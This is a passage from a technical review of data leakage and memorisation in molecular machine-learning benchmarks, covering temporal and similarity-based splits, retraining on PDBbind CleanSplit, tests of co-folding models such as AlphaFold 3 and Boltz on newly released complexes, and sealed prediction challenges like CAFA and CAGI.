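A temporal split is more complicated when a model predicts several properties at once. *Prediction of Permeability and Efflux Using Multitask Learning* (Ohlsson, Ghiandoni and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the drug company AstraZeneca on how 22,907 compounds pass through layers of cells. The company used four laboratory tests, and 43% of the compounds had results from more than one, so a compound that was new to one test could already have results from another.

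Ohlsson and colleagues compared two rules for splitting the data. The permissive rule allowed a compound to appear in both the training and test sets, with results from different tests. The strict rule removed a compound from training if any of its results were in the test set. They repeated each comparison with five successive cutoffs. The prediction errors were similar overall, perhaps because at most 9.3% of the test compounds also appeared in training under the permissive rule.

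The permissive rule does not leak if chemists normally have one test result before they need a prediction of another, because the model would have that information in real use too. If they need predictions before making the compound, the rule does leak, and the strict rule is safer. However, the strict rule leaves less data to test on. By the last of the five cutoffs, the test set for one laboratory test contained less than 1% of that test's 3,081 measurements.

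Shared training also had a legitimate benefit under the permissive rule. AstraZeneca had introduced one of the tests later than the others, so the first three training sets contained none of its results. The model's error on that test still fell as results from the other tests were added. A lower error at a later cutoff therefore does not show that the answers themselves have leaked.

More training data did not always reduce the error. In some cases, the error fell, rose at a later cutoff and then fell again. A result from one cutoff date can therefore be unusually good or bad because of the compounds that chemists happened to test next. Repeating the split at several dates gives some idea of how large this effect is.

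### Retraining after deleting related items

Deleting related items from the training data, unlike moving the dividing line, leaves the test set unchanged, so any change in the score must come from training. Graber and colleagues did this for the binding-strength benchmark described in the introduction, where 49% of the complexes had a close match in the PDBbind training collection. They deleted the training complexes that resembled test complexes, about 4% of the total, then removed another 7.8% to reduce repetition within the training data. They named the result PDBbind CleanSplit.

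They retrained a well-known model called Pafnucy on both versions. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, rose from 1.046 to 1.484. The scale is logarithmic, so the typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. The look-up baseline had an error of 1.517 when it could use the full collection, hardly worse than Pafnucy's 1.484. GenScore, a newer model, lost much less accuracy and had an error of 1.362 after retraining.

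The smaller training set probably does not explain Pafnucy's decline. Removing the repetitive complexes improved the benchmark results of GEMS, Graber and colleagues' own model, even though it left 1,451 fewer training examples.

GEMS also shows which predictions had benefited from the related items. Of the 285 benchmark complexes, 144 had no close match even in the full training data. The last row below follows approximately from the other two:

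| Benchmark complexes | Error after training on all of PDBbind | Error after training on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| All 285 | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| 144 without a close match | 1.483 | 1.367 |
| 141 with a close match | about 0.88 | about 1.24 |

Deleting related items from the training data made GEMS worse on complexes that had previously had a close match there and better on the rest. The overall error rose only slightly because these changes partly cancelled out. Comparing only the overall errors would therefore favor the version trained on the full collection, even though it was worse on unfamiliar complexes.

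Graber and colleagues also removed all information about the protein from GEMS's inputs. After training on the full collection, this version had an error of 1.424, lower than that of several published models that used both the protein and the small molecule. Binding depends on both, so a model that sees only the small molecule should predict it poorly. The full collection had let the model do well by recognising molecules. This worked less well after training on CleanSplit, where the close matches were gone, and the error rose to 1.572.

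Few published models can be checked this way. Graber and colleagues tried to retrain the best-performing ones but succeeded with only two, GenScore and Pafnucy. For most of the others, either the training data was not public, or the code was missing, covered only prediction, or came without training instructions.

Li and colleagues combined retraining with a test on later data. They retrained four methods on Leak-Proof PDBBind, their reorganised version of PDBBind, and compared them with the originals. The originals did better on the new test set, but only because their training data overlapped with it. A fairer comparison required complexes that neither version had trained on.

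Li and colleagues built the BDB2020+ test set from binding measurements added after 2020 to BindingDB, another public database, which they matched to structures in the PDB. The molecule had to have the same number of non-hydrogen atoms, and the protein's sequence had to match exactly, because a single mutation can change how tightly a molecule binds. This left 130 complexes, of which 115 had exact measurements. They also applied the similarity limits from Leak-Proof PDBBind, so the set was both later than the training data and screened for related items.

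On BDB2020+, the retrained methods generally did much better than the originals. Retraining also helped when Li and colleagues replaced the experimental structures with poses from a docking program, which is closer to ordinary practice because chemists rarely have an experimental structure in advance. The result for GEMS on unfamiliar complexes was similar. In both studies, separating the training data from the test data corrected the score and also produced models that made better predictions for new cases.

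Some of the improvement on BDB2020+ may come from cleaner training data rather than the new split, because Li and colleagues also removed molecules unlike drugs, rare chemical elements and structures with atoms too close together. BDB2020+ is also small. With 115 complexes, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and measured binding strengths, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.63.

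Researchers still use the Leak-Proof PDBBind splits, but not always as Li and colleagues intended. Li and colleagues defined three versions of the test set by the quality of the structures and measurements. They applied the same similarity limits to all three, so a fall in accuracy from one version to the next would not show how well a model performs on complexes less similar to its training data. *HonestAffinity* (2026), however, describes the versions as increasingly strict filters for similarity to the training data.

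## Newly released protein structures as a test of memorisation

Training the largest structure-prediction models takes so much computing power that outsiders can rarely retrain them without the items related to the test data. Evaluators can instead test the finished models on structures released after the training cutoff. Researchers have done this for co-folding models, which predict the structure of a protein and its bound ligand together. In the largest test, on thousands of complexes, accuracy fell as the complexes became less like the training data. In a later test, on hundreds of ligands of a single viral protein, accuracy was not meaningfully related to similarity to the training data.

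### How co-folding models work

Docking, the older method, starts from a known protein structure and searches for the ligand's pose in it. Most docking programs hold the protein fixed, although the pocket often changes shape when a ligand binds.

A co-folding model's inputs are the protein's amino-acid sequence, a list of the ligand's atoms and bonds, and usually an alignment of related protein sequences. One part of the model turns these into numbers that describe the relationship between every pair of units, such as two amino acids, or an amino acid and a ligand atom. Another part, the diffusion module, starts from random atomic positions and refines them step by step into a structure that fits those numbers. Different random starts can give different structures, so users generate several and usually keep the one to which the model gives the highest confidence score.

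Škrinjar and colleagues tested four co-folding models with similar designs: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, consists of the 2,600 complexes described earlier, all newer than the models' training data. They included only X-ray structures that passed quality checks, because an error in the experimental structure would look like an error in the prediction. Each model generated 25 structures per complex. The main comparison covers only the roughly 2,300 of 3,047 ligands that all four models handled.

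A prediction counted as a success if it met two conditions:

- The ligand's root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) was below 2 ångströms. This is the typical distance between the predicted and true positions of its atoms, after superimposing the two binding sites.
- Its LDDT-PLI was above 0.8. This score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the prediction reproduces the distances between the ligand and the surrounding protein.

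Docking studies usually apply only the RMSD condition, because the protein structure is given. A co-folding model also predicts the protein, so it can put the ligand in the right place inside a badly modelled pocket. About 8% of all the predictions met the RMSD condition but failed on LDDT-PLI.

### Accuracy by similarity to the training data

Škrinjar and colleagues grouped the ligands by how similar their pocket and pose were to those of the closest training complex. All four models succeeded more often in the groups with higher similarity, and AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead of the others. In the group with the lowest similarity, its success rate was the 29% mentioned earlier. By the same definition of success, *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* reports 61% for FoldBench, a benchmark that is not limited to unfamiliar complexes.

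The models usually found the right pocket and modelled its overall shape well in at least 90% of complexes. Even low-scoring complexes often have a closely related protein in the training data, so most of the failures seem to come from new ligand poses in familiar pockets.

Some of the successes in the low bands involved ligands that are very common in the PDB, such as cofactors (helper molecules that many enzymes need) and close analogues of amino acids and nucleotides. Škrinjar and colleagues called a ligand prevalent if more than 100 training complexes contained a near-identical one, whatever the protein. Removing the prevalent ligands eliminated most of the exceptions at the low end, so success rose more evenly with similarity. The models may have learned how such molecules bind from examples in many different pockets. That would be a useful kind of generalisation, but few drug-like molecules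 have that many structures.

The trend remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, so it was not caused by a few heavily studied proteins, such as the coronavirus protein mentioned earlier and the protein kinases (136 structures). The models' own rankings of the 25 predicted structures were usually not much better than a random choice, but this was not the main cause either, because accuracy still rose with similarity when the researchers used the true structure to pick the best of the 25. In the low-similarity bands, the models often failed to generate any correct pose.

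Physical plausibility did not clearly depend on similarity. The PoseBusters software, which accompanies the benchmark of the same name, checks for faults such as overlapping atoms or a ligand in mirror-image form. Of the successful predictions, 67% passed every check where similarity was below 50 and 72% where it was above, a difference within the margin of error. Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that steers the diffusion step away from impossible geometry, fixed most of the faults, but its accuracy depended on similarity as much as that of Boltz-1.

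### Redocking and copied poses

Low-similarity complexes might simply be harder, for instance because their ligands are larger or more flexible. Škrinjar and colleagues examined this by running other methods on complexes with one protein and one ligand, leaving out the prevalent ligands. They compared results on 727 complexes, taking the best of 25 poses from every method. Three of their five comparisons matter most here:

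| Method | Protein structure | How the ligand is placed | Success across the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redocking | the true structure, with the ligand removed | the docking program Glide, in the true pocket | about the same in every band |
| Docking into a prediction | AlphaFold 3's prediction | Glide, in the pocket AlphaFold 3 chose | higher with greater similarity |
| Copied pose | a model built from the nearest training complex | laid over the ligand in that complex | close to AlphaFold 3 in the high bands |

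The redocking result is evidence against the idea that the low-band ligands are harder to fit. If they were, Glide should have been less accurate on them too. However, redocking uses a pocket that already has the right shape for the ligand, so it can't rule out that the pocket's shape is harder to predict in the low bands.

Pocket shape seems to matter. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave Glide the true pocket location but kept AlphaFold 3's protein structure, the results improved only where AlphaFold 3 had the wrong location. The remaining problem was the protein's detailed shape, where small errors can make a docking program fail even when the pocket looks well modelled overall. Some of AlphaFold 3's own decline in the low bands may therefore come from the pocket and not only from the ligand.

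The copied-pose method works like the look-up models described earlier. It finds the largest fragment that the new ligand shares with the ligand in the nearest training complex, lays the new ligand over that fragment, and adjusts it slightly to remove clashes. On RMSD alone, the method came close to AlphaFold 3 in the high bands. It did less well when LDDT-PLI counted too, because the adjustments changed the distances between ligand and protein.

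Copying alone could thus account for much of the success on familiar complexes. The comparison somewhat favours copying, however, because Škrinjar and colleagues used the true pose, which a real user doesn't have, to find the nearest training complex. Similar scores also don't prove that AlphaFold 3 copies, because a model that had learned general rules of binding would do well on the same complexes.

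Errors are more revealing, since a model that copies should make different mistakes from one that applies general rules. In one complex, all four models built part of the ligand in its mirror-image form, although the input specified the correct one. The incorrect form resembled the matching part of the ligand in the nearest training complex. Škrinjar and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers mutated binding pockets in ways that should disrupt binding, but the models' predictions did not reflect the change. Both findings fit memorisation better than they fit the models having learned the physics.

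### Exceptions to the similarity trend

Similarity predicts average accuracy better than it predicts whether an individual prediction is correct. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (Broster, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) analysed predictions by seven models on Runs N' Poses and measured how well pocket and pose similarity separated correct top predictions from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.771. Protein sequence identity and ligand fingerprints did worse.

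Some exceptions were extreme. One complex had a similarity of only 4.6, yet every model got all 25 poses right. Another had a similarity of 90.2, and four of the six models that attempted it produced no correct pose. Across the seven models, there were 367 cases in which a complex had a similarity of at least 80 and the model got none of the 25 poses right.

Broster and colleagues found that agreement among a model's 25 poses was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.866. Top predictions were right 82% of the time when agreement was high but similarity was low, compared with 31% when similarity was high but agreement was low.

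Agreement could still result from memorisation. A model might produce the same pose 25 times because it has learned a general rule, or because it has memorised something that the similarity measure misses. Broster and colleagues raise the second possibility. Agreement and similarity were also moderately correlated. Agreement is useful in practice because a chemist with a new complex can calculate it without knowing the true pose.

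### Boltz-1 and Boltz-2

More data might help a model that generalises poorly because it was trained on too few structures. Boltz-2's later cutoff, 1 June 2023, gave it more than 25,000 PDB entries that Boltz-1 did not have. Škrinjar and colleagues compared the two models on complexes released after that date. For each model, they assigned every complex to a band using the PDB as it stood at that model's cutoff.

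A later cutoff moves some complexes into higher bands. Within a band, Boltz-2 showed no discernible improvement over Boltz-1.

An overall score would give a different impression. In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) used 702 of the same later complexes and counted how often a randomly chosen pose had an RMSD below 2 ångströms. The rate was 70.8% for Boltz-1 and 78.0% for Boltz-2. The complexes in both tests postdate both training cutoffs, so none was itself in the training data.

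For example, suppose a model succeeds on 40% of complexes whose similarity to the training data is below 50 and 80% of those above it. If 30% of the test set is below 50, the overall success rate is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 80 = 68%. If new training data moves a third of those low-similarity complexes above 50, the rate becomes 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72%, although the model is no better in either similarity range. The gain helps anyone who works on the newly covered proteins, but it doesn't extend to complexes that still lack relatives in the training data.

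Another result is harder to explain this way. Dobles and colleagues, who work at the drug-discovery company Genesis Molecular AI, also tested the models on 111 unpublished structures from the company's own projects, intended to differ from public data. On these, Boltz-1 succeeded 33% of the time and Boltz-2 59%, by the same single-pose measure. Boltz-2 may have generalised better, or the newer public data may have included proteins related to the company's targets. Because the structures all came from one company, they may also cover few proteins, and a large improvement on one or two of these could produce much of the gap. Besides changing the cutoff, Boltz-2's developers added molecular simulations and laboratory measurements to its training.

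*Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* (Fonteyne, Badr and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test on 57 protein–peptide complexes released after 1 June 2023, graded by their resemblance to older structures. Co-folding models did better than docking programs when the training data contained related complexes, but the docking program HADDOCK did better than all of them when it didn't. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on a benchmark of structures that predate its training cutoff, but it lost more accuracy on unfamiliar complexes than AlphaFold 3 did. These comparisons are rough because the 57 complexes are spread over four grades. Docking also has the advantage of starting from a known protein structure.

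### The Mac1 structures

Mac1 is part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein and a possible target for antiviral drugs. While searching for molecules that block it, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) determined crystal structures for about 1,000 small molecules bound to it. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, they used 551 of these structures to test three co-folding models and a docking program. They left out ligands that the X-ray data did not show clearly, and 489 remained. Almost none of these structures had been public before, so the test does not depend on release dates alone.

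Kim and colleagues gave the docking program, DOCK3.7, a more realistic task than Glide had in the redocking test. They used it to dock all the ligands into one fixed Mac1 structure, which had been determined with an earlier inhibitor.

| Method | Ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of the true position | Ligand RMSD below 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 92% | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | 90% | about 70% |
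| Boltz-2 | 91% | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 | 80% | 40% |

To look for memorisation, Kim and colleagues matched each test ligand with the most similar ligand deposited before the cutoff. They measured similarity both by fingerprint and by the share of non-hydrogen atoms in the largest common fragment. AlphaFold 3's error did not correlate meaningfully with either measure. Most fingerprint similarities were around 0.2 or 0.35, below the 0.4 threshold that Steshin uses, so most of these ligands were new by that standard. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the poses of some of the least similar ligands to within 1 ångström.

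The models were much worse at predicting how the protein moves. In 19 structures, part of the protein's backbone near the pocket had flipped over. AlphaFold 3 predicted this flip in four of them, and in eight other structures where it had not happened. In another 20 structures, a loop had swung open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 missed all of them. It often placed the ligand correctly anyway. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the view that co-folding models learn recurring patterns of interaction rather than the underlying physics. They add that contacts with neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which the models had no information about, may have helped hold some of the unusual shapes in place.

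Every method got the pose of one ligand wrong. The ligand contained a purine, a ring system also found in the natural molecule that binds to Mac1, but the rest of it was long and flexible. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 both gave high confidence scores to their wrong poses, probably because they had placed the purine in its usual position. Across the whole set, the two models' errors were strongly correlated (0.72), while AlphaFold 3's errors correlated less with those of the docking program (0.45).

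Kim and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores could tell binders from non-binders. They used molecules from earlier searches against three other proteins, and most of these molecules were very unlike known ligands. AlphaFold 3's confidence score had AUCs of 0.46, 0.56 and 0.61, compared with 0.71 to 0.79 for docking. Docking had an advantage because it had been used to pick most of the molecules. Even so, the good results on Mac1 poses are a poor guide to how well AlphaFold 3 finds new binders for other proteins.

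### How far the two studies conflict

Škrinjar and colleagues found that accuracy depends strongly on similarity, but Kim and colleagues found that it doesn't. Much of this difference probably comes from how they measured similarity. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands' chemical structures. All their ligands bind in the same site of one protein, Mac1, and structures of that site were already public. Pocket coverage, one of the two factors in Škrinjar and colleagues' measure, should therefore be close to its maximum for nearly every Mac1 complex.

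The other factor is overlap between the poses, which can be high even when the ligands have different fingerprints. For example, a Mac1 ligand with a fingerprint similarity of 0.25 to an older ligand might fill the pocket in much the same way, with an overlap of 0.7. If the pocket coverage is 1, the complex scores 70 and falls in a high band. A test that contains mostly such complexes could show no link between performance and fingerprint similarity even if a model relied heavily on memorised poses.

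The training data also contained a lot of information about Mac1 ligands. Up to 326 of the team's own molecules were in public databases before the cutoffs, mostly small fragments and early candidates. The test ligands shared around 60% of their atoms with the closest earlier ligand and fell into only four main groups, each with a common fragment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the success rates. The 489 structures also give much less information about proteins in general than 489 structures of different proteins would.

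The studies also define success differently. Kim and colleagues required only an RMSD below 2 ångströms. A correctly placed ligand beside a loop in the wrong position would pass their test but could fail in Runs N' Poses, where the distances to the protein count too. This makes the 70% hard to compare with any rate from Runs N' Poses. The different definitions can't explain why the trend is missing from Kim and colleagues' results, though, since Škrinjar and colleagues found the same trend when they used RMSD alone.

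The two studies still partly conflict. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the main weakness was predicting new poses in familiar pockets, and Mac1 is a familiar pocket. If a large share of its 489 ligands bind in poses unlike any in the training data, a 70% success rate would be strong evidence of generalisation. If most of them repeat older poses, the studies agree. Scoring the Mac1 complexes by pocket and pose similarity to the training data would show which is the case.

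Boltz-2's result also doesn't fit a simple memorisation account. It had the latest training cutoff of the three models, so it could have trained on the most Mac1 structures, but it was the least accurate. Having more related structures available for training evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate predictions.

The Mac1 test resembles a chemist's lead optimisation on a protein with many public structures, where AlphaFold 3 or Chai-1 seems likely to be right more often than not. The low-similarity bands of Runs N' Poses are a better guide to accuracy when a ligand may bind in a way nobody has seen before.

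### AlphaFold 3's results on PoseBusters

The choice of measure may also explain an odd result on PoseBusters. In *SIGMADOCK*, Prat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared their docking model with AlphaFold 3 on the benchmark's 308 complexes, grouped by how closely the protein's sequence matched one in each model's training data. The table gives the share of complexes with a pose that was accurate and physically valid, with the number of complexes in brackets.

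| Sequence similarity to training data | SigmaDock | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| below 30% | 72% (109) | 87% (38) |
| 30–95% | 79% (76) | 82% (83) |
| 95–100% | 87% (123) | 78% (187) |

AlphaFold 3 did best on the least familiar proteins, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. But that group has only 38 complexes, and the 9-point difference between the top and bottom rows has a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily have produced it. A protein with an unfamiliar sequence can also have a familiar pocket and pose, and by that measure 87% of PoseBusters complexes score above 50. The figures are therefore weak evidence against the trend in Runs N' Poses, but they do show that sorting by protein sequence can fail to reveal it.

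SigmaDock's accuracy rose with sequence similarity, and the 15-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. Like Glide in the redocking test, SigmaDock starts from the true protein structure and pocket. Glide, which uses a physics-based scoring function, did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes. The contrast fits the idea that learned methods depend more on their training data, though the two tests used different complexes and measures of similarity.

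### Later models

Pearl, the model that Dobles and colleagues introduced in October 2025, has the same PDB cutoff as AlphaFold 3. Its developers also trained it on many artificial complexes, which they generated from older structures with physics-based methods. In experiments with a smaller version, accuracy rose steadily with the share of artificial data.

They reported that Pearl produced an accurate and physically valid pose for 85.2% of the 702 later complexes from Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. These figures allow each model five attempts and count the best one. Most of the lead comes from physical validity:

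| Success on 702 complexes | Pearl | AlphaFold 3 | Boltz-1x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random pose, RMSD below 2 Å | 79.0% | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| One random pose, also physically valid | 67.9% | 61.1% | 69.9% |
| Best of five, RMSD below 2 Å | 85.9% | 83.6% | 75.6% |
| Best of five, also physically valid | 85.2% | 74.4% | 74.3% |

On accuracy alone, Pearl was only 1.4 points ahead with one pose and 2.3 points ahead with five. When the single pose also had to be valid, Boltz-1x scored higher than Pearl. Picking the best of five requires the true structure, which users don't have. Dobles and colleagues found that choosing by confidence score was no better than choosing at random for any of the models, so the single-pose rows are closer to what a user would get. Users can improve somewhat on those results by discarding invalid poses, since validity can be checked without the true structure.

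The 702 complexes are also mostly familiar. Only 96 (14%) have a similarity below 50, while 273 (39%) score 80 or more. Dobles and colleagues report that Pearl generally led in the least familiar groups, and they conclude that it learns transferable rules instead of memorising. But the least familiar group contains only 12 complexes, so one prediction changes the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Dobles and colleagues also describe errors that look like memorisation. For example, Pearl and Boltz-2 both placed one inhibitor of the coronavirus main protease in a part of the pocket that other inhibitors occupy in the training data, but it binds in a different part.

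*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (September 2026) gives results for newer models on the 90 ligands in the lowest band of the full benchmark. It also presents SoupFold, which averages four models' internal descriptions of a complex, then uses one of those models to generate the structure.

| Model | Success on FoldBench (526 cases) | Success in the lowest band of Runs N' Poses (90 ligands) |
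|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| Protenix-v1 | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |
| ESMFold2 with SoupFold | 67.7% | 28.9% |

ESMFold2 and Protenix-v1 scored higher than AlphaFold 3 on FoldBench, but not in the lowest band. SoupFold raised ESMFold2's score by 3.4 points on FoldBench and by 1.1 points, or one ligand, in the lowest band. That band has so few ligands that a real improvement of several points could go unnoticed. Still, these models all scored much lower on the unfamiliar complexes than on FoldBench, and the best of them only equalled AlphaFold 3 there.

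## Challenges in which predictions are sealed before the answers exist

The structures in the co-folding tests already existed when researchers ran the models, so a developer with access to them could run a test, adjust the model and run it again. In a sealed challenge, teams submit their predictions before the answers exist, which prevents the kind of tuning Ng and colleagues did when they used their newer enzymes to choose a setting.

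Sealing also removes the need to trust a stated training cutoff. *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching* (2026) tested language models on 1,057 entries that Swiss-Prot created in 2025, but acknowledges that the same sequences or related annotations may have been available elsewhere before then. A sealed prediction can use only information available by the submission deadline, whatever the model's developers say about its training data. Archived real-time forecasts have the same advantage.

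### How CAFA works

The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA) is a challenge to predict what proteins do. It has run about every three years since 2010. Teams describe each protein with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary with three parts: molecular function (what the protein does chemically), biological process (what larger activity it contributes to) and cellular component (where in the cell it works). The terms form a hierarchy, so a protein with a specific term also has the more general terms above it.

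Jiang, Oron and colleagues (2016), in *An expanded evaluation of protein function prediction methods shows an improvement*, describe the second round, CAFA2:

1. **Target release.** In September 2013, the organisers published 100,816 protein sequences from 27 species.
2. **Submission deadline (*t*0).** By January 2014, teams had to submit a score of up to 1 for each pair of protein and term they wanted to predict.
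3. **Accumulation.** The organisers waited eight months while biologists published experiments and curators added the results to databases.
4. **Scoring (*t*1).** In September 2014, the organisers scored 126 methods from 56 research groups on the 3,681 proteins that had gained suitable labels.

Nobody knew at the deadline which 3.7% of the targets would count.

The main measure is the F1 score from the enzyme tests, calculated at every threshold from 0.01 to 1. Suppose a protein has four true terms. At a threshold of 0.5, a method predicts three terms, two of them correct, for an F1 of 0.57. At 0.3 it predicts five, three of them correct, for an F1 of 0.67. CAFA averages precision and recall over proteins and reports the F1 at the best threshold, called Fmax. The organisers use the answers to find that threshold, so Fmax is slightly higher than the score a user could expect with a threshold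 chosen in advance.

CAFA groups the scored proteins by what experiments had shown about them at the deadline:

| Type | Experimental labels at *t*0 | New labels by *t*1 |
|---|---|---|
| No-knowledge | none in any part of the ontology | in at least one part |
| Limited-knowledge | in one or two parts | in a part that had none |
| Partial-knowledge | in the part being scored | further terms in that same part |

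For example, a protein with a known biological process that gains its first molecular function is a limited-knowledge protein for molecular function. If it already had one molecular function and gains another, it is a partial-knowledge protein. The first CAFA round scored only no-knowledge proteins. Kahanda, Funk and colleagues (2015), in *A close look at protein function prediction evaluation protocols*, considered CAFA2's inclusion of annotated proteins more realistic because it is closer to how labels accumulate. The partial-knowledge category, added later, extends this to proteins that gain new labels in a part of the ontology where they already had some.

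### Results from CAFA2 to CAFA5

Organisers can score stored predictions again on later labels, which lets them compare methods from different rounds on the same proteins. Jiang and colleagues did this with 357 proteins for molecular function and 699 for biological process, and the top CAFA2 methods beat the top CAFA1 methods. The newer methods also had more labels to learn from, so Jiang and colleagues tested a simple baseline with both the older and the newer database. The baseline, which uses the search program BLAST to find similar sequences and copies their labels, gained nothing from the newer database on molecular function and only a little on biological process. The larger database therefore probably doesn't explain all of the progress.

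The best CAFA2 methods had an Fmax of about 0.6 for molecular function and just under 0.4 for biological process. For cellular component, they did no better than a baseline that gives every protein the same terms, scored by how common each term is. According to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), the CAFA3 method GOLabeler was well ahead on molecular function, but the other leading methods had hardly improved since CAFA2. The best method for cellular component still came from CAFA2.

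CAFA4 had by far the longest wait, with labels accumulating for five years. Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues (2026), in *On the state of protein function prediction*, cover 148 methods from 70 research groups and 46,205 proteins. Predictions in the traditional settings had clearly improved since CAFA2 in all three parts of the ontology, though several CAFA2 and CAFA3 methods still reached the top ten in many comparisons. Performance was weaker on partial-knowledge proteins, which already have some known functions, and Ramola and colleagues conclude that predicting the rest needs a new class of methods.

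The CAFA5 organizers released the targets on 17 April 2023 and closed submissions on 21 August, this time using the competition site Kaggle. De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, found that predictions were more accurate than in any earlier round. They credit protein language models, predicted structures and the growing number of experimental labels. They too found that methods underused a protein's existing labels.

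### Answers already in the literature

A label can be new to the database even though the discovery behind it is old. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2013) independently analysed predictions from 16 of the 56 algorithms in the first round, plus two baselines based on sequence similarity. At best, about 15% of predictions were informative, and the existing literature and annotations already implied many of these. Gillis and Pavlidis call such already-implied predictions "post-dictions".

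CAFA let teams use any data, so they were allowed to find a protein's function in an old paper. Doing so helps curators with a backlog, but it is weak evidence that a method can discover unknown functions, as with EnzymeHunter's prediction for elongation factor Tu-A. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues addressed this in CAFA5 by also examining performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

A challenge with sealed predictions can still use a poor scoring measure. Gillis and Pavlidis applied their interpretation of the first round's announced scoring rule to a method that gives every protein only the most general term, "molecular function". The method scored 0.19 out of 1, although its predictions gave no useful information about any protein. Of the 18 methods they examined, only six beat a baseline of common terms on molecular function, and only three did on biological process. Later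 rounds added a measure that gives more weight to rare, specific terms.

### Which proteins gain labels

Biologists choose which proteins to study, so those that gain labels between *t*0 and *t*1 are not a random sample. In CAFA2, more than 80% of the no-knowledge proteins from prokaryotes came from two species, *Escherichia coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In the cellular component category, 21 of the 22 such proteins came from *E. coli*. A method's score on these proteins is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on most other bacteria.

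The newly labelled proteins may also be easier than the rest. Gillis and Pavlidis suspected that many of the roughly 46,000 targets without new labels had no close relatives among the labelled proteins. The new labels in the enzyme tests were unusually hard, but new labels can be harder than earlier ones and still easier than what remains.

One way to avoid this selection is to test nearly every gene in an organism for the same function. For CAFA3, Zhou and colleagues switched off genes one at a time in the fungus *Candida albicans* and checked whether it could still form a wrinkled biofilm, a layer of cells growing together. Of the 2,746 genes screened, 245 were necessary for forming the biofilm, and the database had listed only five of them. No method had an AUC above 0.60. The methods did no better on biofilm formation in *P. aeruginosa*, where simple baselines using data on which genes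 are active together beat all of them.

Selection bias may not be the only cause of these low scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that broad activities such as biofilm formation may be harder to predict, and biological processes had low scores in the ordinary evaluation too. The screen also failed to confirm 29 genes that the database linked to biofilms. Some of these matter only in other strains or growing conditions, so even an experimental label depends partly on how the laboratory did the experiment.

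### Correct predictions that nobody has confirmed

CAFA counts a predicted function as an error if no experiment has confirmed it by *t*1. Suppose a method predicts ten terms for a protein and eight are true, but laboratories have confirmed only four. Its measured precision is 40%, but its real precision is 80%. A second method that predicts only the four confirmed terms scores 100% and ranks higher, although it found half as many of the protein's functions.

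Predictions counted as errors may be right often enough to matter. In Mousefunc, an earlier challenge on mouse genes, assessors manually checked 36 confident predictions that had counted as errors. According to Gillis and Pavlidis, about 60% had support in the literature. The share among all apparent errors is probably lower, because the assessors chose high-scoring predictions.

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *LAFA* that CAFA's first accumulation period typically lasts only four to six months, so a method may score poorly for predicting functions that laboratories confirm a year later. Ramola and colleagues found that rankings in the traditional settings stayed stable over CAFA4's five years, which suggests that short waits lower the scores without greatly changing the order of the methods. Rankings on partial-knowledge proteins were less stable, so early results for those proteins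 deserve less confidence.

LAFA is a server that repeats the evaluation whenever new labels come out, about every eight weeks. Developers submit their method in a container, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. The container works offline, so the method can't fetch later data. If developers retrain a method on newer labels, the server can compare the old and new versions on the same proteins to measure how much the newer labels helped.

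LAFA seals the methods, submitted as containers, instead of their predictions. In its first trial, Phan and colleagues generated predictions retrospectively for 7,401 proteins that they already knew had gained labels between the September 2025 and March 2026 releases. The trial therefore relied on the methods' stated training dates, the latest of which was mid-2025. Future rounds can use the date each container arrived. Phan and colleagues also propose a private set of newly curated labels, which would let them score new methods immediately.

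Unconfirmed answers can distort an unsealed temporal test in the same way. *VarPPUD* (Yin, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on genetic variants from patients with undiagnosed diseases up to 2021 and tested it on patients from 2022 to 2024. Its "unlikely pathogenic" class includes some variants only because their effect is hard to confirm soon. If one of these turns out to cause disease, a prediction now scored as correct will have been wrong.

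### CAGI 6 and circular labels

In function prediction, the new labels mostly come from experiments, but labels for genetic variants can come partly from the predictors themselves. In a missense variant challenge in the sixth round of the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI), teams had to score every missense variant that a change to one DNA letter can produce. The organisers then waited for clinical databases to label some of them as pathogenic (disease-causing) or benign.

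Submissions closed in October 2021. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* (Rastogi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) scored the predictions on 6,103 pathogenic and 4,353 benign variants labelled by April 2023. It excluded variants that three major databases had already classified around the deadline, and other variants affecting the same protein positions.

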